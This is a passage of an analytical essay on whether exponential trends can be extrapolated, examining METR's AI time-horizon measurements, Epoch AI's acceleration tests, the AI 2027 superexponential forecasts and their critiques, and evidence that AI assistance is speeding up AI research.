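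The speed projection also conflicted with relativity, which rules out travel faster than light and means that approaching that speed takes enormous amounts of energy. Accelerating a 100-tonne craft to 99.99% of the speed of light would take about a thousand years of the world's present energy use. Stine had another curve to account for this energy, which projected that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. But he had extended both curves by the same method, so neither independently supported the other.

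The forecasts also differ on the third question. Both superpowers were paying for long-range missiles, which need most of the speed of a satellite, but no buyer had a comparable need for near-infinite speed. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's missile programme, connected missiles to spaceflight in the title of a February 1957 speech, *ICBM – a Step Toward Space Conquest*, when the American government was playing down satellites.

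When aircraft speeds still appeared to be rising exponentially, Robert Cockburn argued in *A New Phase in Aviation?* (1968) that forecasters needed a new basis for prediction. He noted that speeds had doubled every decade for more than fifty years, but argued that the factors behind the growth had changed, with economic considerations increasingly dominating design. He correctly expected subsonic aircraft to remain the mainstay for many years, but wrongly expected civil demand for supersonic flights to grow. The IPCC's *Aircraft Historical and Future Developments* puts the cruising speed of airliners at about 450 knots in the late 1950s and about 500 in the 1990s. If it had doubled every decade, it would have exceeded 7,000 knots by the late 1990s.

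Cockburn's warning was better than a general claim that some barrier must lie ahead, because it gave economic reasons why buyers would stop paying for speed. A year earlier, the engineer F. H. Clauser (1967) had observed that engineers' forecasts of a levelling-off nearly always proved too cautious, because the immediate problems looked so formidable. Even after Sputnik, the director of a well-known American planetarium did not expect a crewed trip to the Moon until about 2000.

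On the fourth question, the case for projecting the trend is stronger for computing than for speed. Relay machines, vacuum-tube computers and transistor computers did calculations for much the same kinds of customer, so demand for the old device helped pay for the new one. Rockets did not replace trains, and train fares did not pay for rockets.

Computing also has a physical advantage, because digital circuits can keep shrinking without losing their function, whereas a faster vehicle always needs more energy. The roboticist Rodney Brooks explains this with a pile of sand that represents "yes" if it is there and "no" if it is not. Half as much sand works just as well, and so does half of that. But a pile of a million grains can be halved only about twenty times before a single grain is left, so this argument supports projecting the trend only up to a limit.

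The same questions distinguish two trends within the chip industry. In a 1975 speech, Moore extrapolated the growth of silicon wafers, the discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to a diameter of nearly two metres by 2000. According to Kelly, he did this to show how ridiculous extrapolating exponentials can be. Smaller transistors made every chip faster and cheaper, but larger wafers only let manufacturers make more chips at once and required larger machines throughout the factory. Wafers reached 30 centimetres and have stayed there, while the number of transistors per chip has continued to grow.

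## Whether AI progress has accelerated

Unlike vehicle speeds and transistor counts, scores on AI tests don't have units that keep their meaning as performance improves. A rise from 40% to 60% on one test cannot be compared with a rise from 10% to 30% on a harder one, and a test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do, tried to solve this problem by expressing ability in terms of the time humans take to complete tasks.

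### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a program can score. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a script, take a person a few seconds. Another takes about an hour and involves working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then writing a program to do it.

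Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks while METR timed them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. AI models then attempted each task about eight times, with tools that let them run programs and correct their mistakes. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve to the results:

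probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. If β is 0.86, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 24-minute tasks 80% of the time and ten-hour tasks 20% of the time. The curve is logistic, but it describes one model across tasks of different lengths, so it does not imply that progress will level off.

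A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. A model with this horizon does not have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

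### The doubling time since 2019

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to the models in between and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. The horizon of o3 was above the fitted line, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

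In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling times in days for the old and new sets. In the first row, the figure for the new set reuses the old estimates for models released before 2023.

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 | 197 |
| since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
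| since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

With either set of tasks, a later starting date gives a shorter doubling time, as one would expect if progress has accelerated. But switching to the new tasks also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, although the AI models had not changed. The switch lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

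*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. METR needed the new set because it considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old one.

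The headline figure has therefore fallen by about half in twenty months, but this does not show that the doubling time is still shrinking. The new figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR had already found in January for models released since 2024. It is still well below the original interval of 166 to 240 days, so the speed-up relative to the trend since 2019 looks real.

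The time horizons of individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, took this estimate as a sign that her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year was much too low. The 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November is close to her forecast, but it was measured on different tasks.

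### Epoch AI's eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration using four measures:

- METR's time horizon
- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems

The indices use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of whoever answers them. On the mathematics index, for example, a straight line over time means that the odds of solving a typical question multiply by the same factor each year. That is a reasonable definition of steady progress, but a different scale could make the same data curve upwards or downwards. METR's horizon has a more natural scale, on which a straight line in the logarithm means a constant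 doubling time.

Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, a line with a possible break, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that bend upwards, including an exponential and a hyperbola. Because Epoch used the logarithm of METR's horizon, a straight line fitted to it represents exponential growth in the horizon itself, and an exponential represents double exponential growth.

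Epoch fitted each curve to the early data, used it to predict later models, then added one more data point and repeated. The main score was the average error over the six months after each fit. This test is out of sample, unlike the 2011 tests of computing records, so extra parameters don't automatically improve a curve's score.

Progress had accelerated since 2023 on three of the four measures, and the pair of lines gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models.

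WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a real change of pace.

Scoring the curves on later data does not remove hindsight from the test. Epoch compared them in April 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have been a major change. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reason to draw a second line, because the first reasoning model did not come out until that September. The two lines predict well once reasoning models exist, but they could not have predicted the arrival of those models.

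### One new paradigm or continuous acceleration

Several of the upward-bending curves fit the data nearly as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. Like the records in computing and telecommunications, the data are consistent with either continuous acceleration or a single break, in this case the arrival of a new paradigm.

A sudden increase in the growth rate is hard to tell apart from a gradual one, even with good data. Suppose time horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to the end of 2023 and every 3.6 months after that. A smooth curve whose growth rate rises by the same amount each month can stay within a factor of 1.5 of those values until November 2026. That gap is smaller than the typical uncertainty in METR's individual estimates, which is a factor of two in each direction. The two curves would still be within 30% of each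 other in November 2028, but by November 2030 the smooth curve would be more than five times as high as the one with the sudden change. A hyperbola would diverge from the curve with the sudden change sooner.

Knowing what caused the speed-up would help more than fitting another curve. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers made much heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They also let models use more computing power on each answer. Developers can multiply their spending on reinforcement learning many times over while it is a small part of the cost of training, but not once it is most of the cost. This is a reason to expect the speed-up to be temporary, although METR's November estimate shows no return to a doubling time of seven months.

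There is also some evidence of a second speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

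The earlier period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival alone cannot explain the increase. METR's explanation also matches Kurzweil's premise that better tools speed up the making of the next tools. But outsiders cannot check this explanation properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Even if the finding is right, the increase could be a second break rather than continuous acceleration. A second break would still make it riskier to assume that the growth rate will now stay constant.

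### Whether the ruler bends

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficulty rises with length. Difficulty rises fairly steadily over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Curves that allowed for this flat stretch were better than METR's at predicting success on tasks left out of the fit.

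The timing of the leading models' passage through the flat stretch could matter for the question of acceleration. In METR's January revision, GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of an hour. If models needed little extra ability to get from 2 minutes to 30, horizons would have risen quickly in those years even without faster progress.

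There are two reasons to doubt that this explains the speed-up. Growth remained fast after the leading models had passed 30 minutes, and METR's estimates draw on each model's results on tasks of every length, which reduces the effect of one flat stretch. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability without converting it into time, then rescaled the results to METR's chart, they almost exactly reproduced METR's points. The shape of METR's trend therefore seems to reflect a real trend in ability on these tasks, but the number of minutes assigned to a model can be misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

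They add that the relationship may not be steady for tasks longer than those in the set. The next stretch could be flat again or unusually steep, and METR would then measure a change of pace caused by the tasks rather than the models.

### Errors in the human times

If METR overestimated every task's length by a factor of three, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would not change. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move up. Its slope would change only if the factor grew or shrank with task length.

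In a note on the method's limitations, Thomas Kwa of METR passed on a colleague's concern about this kind of error. For most of the longer tasks, the human completion times are only estimates. In the January 2026 set, METR had timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If the estimates for the rest are systematically wrong, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

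Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes further in its objections. METR found many of its contractors through its employees' professional networks, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, though with bonuses for speed. Up to a third of the main set's tasks had published solutions that models could have seen in training. When METR compared its contractors with its own staff on problems in METR's software, the staff were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin expects specialists to shorten the long tasks more than the short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time, and concludes that the benchmark cannot be fixed.

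Growth in task length from 4 minutes to 16 hours takes about eight doublings, or about 28 months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the doubling time had been seven months instead, only four doublings would have fit in that period. In that case, if METR is right about the 4-minute tasks, the tasks it rates at 16 hours would really take about 67 minutes, so METR would have overestimated their length about 14-fold.

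The comparison with METR's staff shows that errors of that size can occur. But they would have to be confined to long tasks, and some of Witkin's own evidence suggests the opposite. In recordings that METR reviewed, contractors spent between 25% and 75% of their time on short tasks reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead inflates the measured length of short tasks the most, so removing it would make growth look faster.

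Readers who replied to Witkin accepted many of the criticisms but argued that the graph is interesting for its steady slope, not for the values on the vertical axis. One suggested that critics predict in writing what a better sample would show, so that someone could test the prediction.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) provided a partial test in late November 2026. It recalculated the trend with uncertain rather than exact human times and included failed attempts, which METR had left out. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. Including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around individual horizons by only 14%, although Witkin had expected that uncertainty to be enormous. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed attempts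 raised them by 28% to 47%.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias without more data from METR. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than the chart shows. The reanalysis also uses the same contractors and tasks as METR's, so it cannot show how well the trend describes other kinds of work.

### Work that a program cannot check

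Almost all the evidence of acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a program can often check an answer immediately, so developers can use such tasks directly for reinforcement learning. Kwa notes that METR's tasks suit this kind of training for the same reason, so models will tend to do better on them than on ordinary work.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. Time horizons also grew exponentially in many of these fields, but their lengths differed greatly. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require looking at a computer screen than on software tasks. This shows that growth was not limited to software, but not that it accelerated. The method works poorly in some fields because the time a person needs for a task does little to predict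 whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian give video understanding as an example.

Even within software, AI models do worse on messier tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 features of real work, such as limited resources or surroundings that change while the model is working. Witkin points out that none of the models tested at the time completed more than 30% of the messier half. But success rates rose at a similar pace on the messier and tidier tasks.

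METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, but the series of measurements is too new to show whether the improvement is speeding up.

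Tests on real office work support the same conclusion about the level of AI capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the pace is slower too. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter than the horizon of 26.7 hours he inferred from Epoch's index. The OpenAI estimate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

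However, an 80% threshold is a harsh test when applied to real work. If, at every task length, more than a fifth of staff requests cannot be completed as written, for example because information is missing, then no model can reach 80%, no matter how capable it becomes. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one objection to his argument.

OpenAI's success rates give a more favourable picture. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the company estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On a success curve with a β of 0.86, that rise implies that the horizon doubled about every four months, close to METR's estimate. The comparison is rough, because the real curve may be flatter and staff may have given the agents different tasks as they improved. Two dates also give only an average growth rate.

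## Forecasts in which each doubling comes faster

A steady exponential and a continuing acceleration both fit METR's measurements so far, but they lead to very different forecasts. In April 2025 a small group of forecasters gave the two equal weight in a model that accompanied *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent during 2027.

The model estimated when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version started from a time horizon of 15 minutes at 80% reliability and extended METR's trend until the horizon was long enough. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the physicist titotal quotes the write-up's rule that, under superexponential growth, "each successive doubling takes 10% less time". The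 AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports weights of 45% for superexponential growth, 45% for a plain exponential and 10% for slower growth.

### A fixed percentage

The first doubling took 4.5 months in the model, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. As a formula, the rule is

H = H0 × (1 − αt/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

where H is the horizon after t months, H0 is the horizon at the start, T is the first doubling time and α is the shrinkage per doubling. With α at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6 and the curve is a hyperbola. In the feedback equation from Kurzweil's model, it corresponds to an exponent of 1.15, where exactly 1 would give a plain exponential.

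The two main forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs. One chose a month and a half of working time, and the other ten years. On a plain exponential with a 4.5-month doubling time, the longer requirement adds more than two years to the wait. On the superexponential curve it adds only about eight months, because the last doublings are short.

The percentage matters far more. The table starts from METR's latest doubling time, 3.6 months, and shows how many months each stretch of growth would take.

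| Shrinkage per doubling | First five doublings | First ten doublings | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.0 | 36.0 | no end |
| 2% | 17.3 | 32.9 | 180 |
| 5% | 16.3 | 28.9 | 72 |
| 10% | 14.7 | 23.4 | 36 |

Counting from November 2026, the singularity would occur in 2041, 2032 or 2029. Yet after five doublings, a 32-fold gain, the four curves are little more than three months apart. This gap is less than one doubling, and METR's estimates for single models are typically uncertain by a doubling in each direction.

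### The argument from unlimited horizons

Suppose an AI system can complete any task that people can, however long, at least 80% of the time. Its 80% time horizon is then infinite, because no task is too long for it. A horizon that grows at a steady exponential rate is finite at every date, so if developers ever build such a system, time horizons must first grow faster than exponentially.

METR's original paper on time horizons made this argument. The first write-up of the AI 2027 model mentioned it but did not rely on it, because success rates might keep falling as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which they do. If every hour of work carries the same chance c of a fatal mistake, the probability of finishing a task of t hours is exp(−ct), and the 50% horizon is 0.693/c. Halving c doubles the horizon, but the horizon is infinite only if the system never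 makes a fatal mistake.

The AI Futures Project now defends the argument by pointing out that the horizon compares AI with people. A system gets as much time for a task as a person would need, so a much faster system can try again after a failure. Programmers who worked 100 times as fast as normal could make a hundred attempts at a very long task in that time. If each independent attempt had only a 1.6% chance of success, and the programmers could tell when they had succeeded, there would be an 80% chance that at least one attempt would work.

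This is a good reply to the worry about mistakes, but it doesn't establish when the bend would come. A horizon of 27 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would exceed a 40-year career in about three and a half years, even if the doubling time never shortened. If the bend came after that, it would hardly affect a forecast of when AI can replace programmers.

The forecasters place the bend earlier by adding the claim that long projects depend on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and that the same skills serve a project of a month or a year. The original write-up includes a guess that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each step is roughly six doublings, so under the 10% rule the second would take about 0.9⁶, or 0.53, times as long as the first, which agrees with the guess.

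According to titotal, the opposite is at least as plausible for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Eli Lifland, one of the two forecasters, later estimated the difficulty of several doublings and then calculated the shrinkage his answers implied. It was about 7% per doubling between tasks of hours and tasks of weeks, and about 30% between weeks and years. By his estimates, a fixed percentage is too aggressive for short horizons and too cautious for long ones.

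### The argument from AI research

AI could also shorten later doublings by helping to build its successors, which is Kurzweil's premise about tools applied to one industry. This argument doesn't depend on how tasks are measured, and it would apply to other measures of AI ability too.

The AI 2027 model added the speedup from AI's help with research separately to every curve, so doublings came faster over time even under its "exponential" option. AI made research on better methods about 1.1 times as fast at the start and, in Lifland's median estimate, 8.5 times as fast by the arrival of a superhuman coder. The model averaged this figure with 1 for computing power, the other source of progress, which AI did not speed up. Overall progress at the end was (8.5 + 1)/2, or about 4.8 times as fast as without AI's help.

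A forecaster can accept either argument without the other. Each doubling of the horizon could require the same amount of research progress while AI sped up that progress. Or later doublings could be easier even if AI gave researchers little help.

### What the critique changed

Titotal objects that the date of the singularity, T/α, does not depend on the starting horizon. A system that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one that started at 15 minutes. The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the system already is. That makes the curve consistent, but the forecast still depends entirely on the present doubling time and the percentage by which each doubling shortens. The original model set that percentage at exactly 10%,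 with no uncertainty.

The critique also fitted two curves, each with three adjustable constants, to METR's eleven data points, and both matched the points closely. The superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before, became infinite by 2030. The other curve, whose exponent was a quadratic function of time, gave a horizon of a few months for the same year.

Run backwards, the model implied that AI had made AI research much faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas one of the forecasters had estimated the effect at between 3% and 30%. The AI Futures Project traced the mismatch to an error in how the code interpolated the speed-up between 1.1 and 8.5. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speed-up of 3.06 instead of the 1.87 Lifland had intended. Correcting this error alone delayed the median arrival date by nine months.

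Further corrections, many of them prompted by another critic, moved Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, roughly doubling the wait from publication. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters also conceded that a graph they had shared widely did not come from the model, and they later found a mistake in the graph's code.

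The forecasters kept the superexponential option and wrote that it had deserved more than 45%. They also argued that combining a flawed explicit model with judgement is better than using judgement alone. The critique had advised people to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but pointed out that such plans must allow for AI arriving early as well as late. That is a fair reason to take early dates seriously, but it doesn't support a particular curve.

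### What past data can show

Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, separated the evidence in METR's measurements from the conceptual arguments for superexponential growth. He thought it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to those measurements. His doubts were about superexponential growth without feedback from AI research, and he was not persuaded that general skills make long projects progressively easier.

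One of the AI 2027 forecasters mostly agreed with him about the data and said that the group's conceptual arguments were its reason for giving weight to the curve. They still disagreed about the skills. Another reader thought the argument from unlimited horizons was the best one and wondered why the forecasters had been so reluctant to rely on it.

Later data have not settled the matter. If α is 10%, the doubling time falls by a tenth of a month every month. Starting at 4.5 months in April 2025, it would have reached 2.6 months by November 2026, not counting any effect of AI on research. The average over those 19 months would have been about 3.6 months. An estimate of 3.6 months for the whole period would therefore fit this curve and a steady exponential equally well, so Hilton's caution about the measurements still holds.

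The *AI Futures Model*, published by the AI Futures Project in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's old model had, largely because it assumed that AI would help less before that point. It kept the old model's fixed percentage, with a median of 8%. Thomas Kwa of METR calls the argument from unlimited horizons a good one, but says there is little data on how superexponential growth will be. An "Automated Coder" is a system so useful that a company would sooner lay off its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. By Kwa's account, changing this one growth parameter moves its arrival between 2028 and 2050.

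These forecasts also depend on the present doubling time. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead cut their estimate of it from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Partly for that reason, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

By August the group preferred to start from how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, rather than from time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the disagreement over the superexponential shape among the "huge weaknesses" of relying on time horizons. If AI makes a programmer 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters extrapolate the time this gain takes to double. The new method is still an extrapolation, but of a quantity much closer to the feedback that the forecast depends on.

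### METR's estimate at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR found that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which is evidence about that feedback. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on model performance, staffing and computing power. The finding covers only well-specified tasks.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a ratio of 1.4, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that it tunes its models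 less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic told METR that it redacted much of the underlying evidence because this material could help other AI developers.

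A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The calculation has three steps:

- Progress comes from better methods as well as from more computing power. If computing power used to supply between a third and a half of progress and its growth has not changed, methods must be improving 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3 times, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
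- Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times as productive.
- Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Allowing for that brings the figure to perhaps 10.

Anthropic staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's result. But people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and Cotra's calculation would give a much lower figure if progress had sped up by 1.4 times instead of 2.

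### The forecasters return to 2027

Before METR's assessment, AI had progressed more slowly than the scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to about 75%.

The group changed its forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

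The new date does not depend entirely on a superexponential curve. Extending the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line also gives a date in 2027. Other simple extrapolations give dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. They share the weakness of extrapolating from a fast period of about a year.

The group also filtered its existing model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. Half of those reach a Superhuman AI Researcher by February 2027. But less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance in even the group's most aggressive forecast. The February date therefore comes from a small share of the simulations, in a model that had just failed an important test. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the failure but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required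 a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

### Shorter timelines and a self-sustaining explosion

Tom Davidson, who studies the possible effects of AI on its own development, uses METR's findings to assess how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress will then keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) finds strong evidence for earlier automation but only moderate evidence for continued acceleration.

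He divides the feedback into three stages. More capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The recent speed-up suggests the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. It also counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold back research from the start. Such a shortage could still appear later, and some new methods may work only in larger models.

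The three stages determine whether doublings get shorter. Let g be the factor by which one doubling of AI capability multiplies research labour, and let a measure how strongly labour raises research output when computing power is fixed. If the next doubling needs h times as much research as the last, the ratio of its duration to the last one's is

r = h / g^a

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that h is 1.5 and a is 0.5. If each doubling triples research labour, r is 0.87 and every doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If it only doubles research labour, r is 1.06 and progress slows. If labour triples but a shortage of computing power lowers a to 0.3, r is 1.08. AI could automate all research in each of these cases, but only the first leads to an explosion.

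### From a fitted percentage to a measured one

The 10% in the AI 2027 model was the forecasters' judgement; they could not derive it from METR's data. Researchers can study g, a and h separately, without waiting for a long-run trend to bend. They can time people with and without AI help, vary the computing power available for experiments, and record how much work each past improvement took.

Measuring the causes can also distinguish between explanations that fit the same curve. The arrival of reinforcement learning, faster growth in computing power and AI's help with research could each produce the same rise in test scores, but the first two would give no reason to expect better AI to speed up further progress. METR used internal data to rule out faster growth in training compute, which it could not have done by fitting a curve to published scores.

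So far these measurements are rough. METR's figure of 80% is a tentative judgement about one company. Even exact values of g, a and h would describe only current AI, and a forecaster would still have to assume that they hold for future systems. Mowshowitz summarises METR as having observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but a bottleneck may be hard to see before research reaches it.

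Cotra's last step suggests a test. Because improvements get harder to find, AI's help has to keep growing or progress will drift back towards the old rate. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate through 2027, with no faster growth in computing power or human staff, that would be good evidence that the feedback is real. Progress would still be exponential, only steeper. An explosion would require the pace itself to keep rising after computing power stopped growing, and no company has yet tested whether it would.
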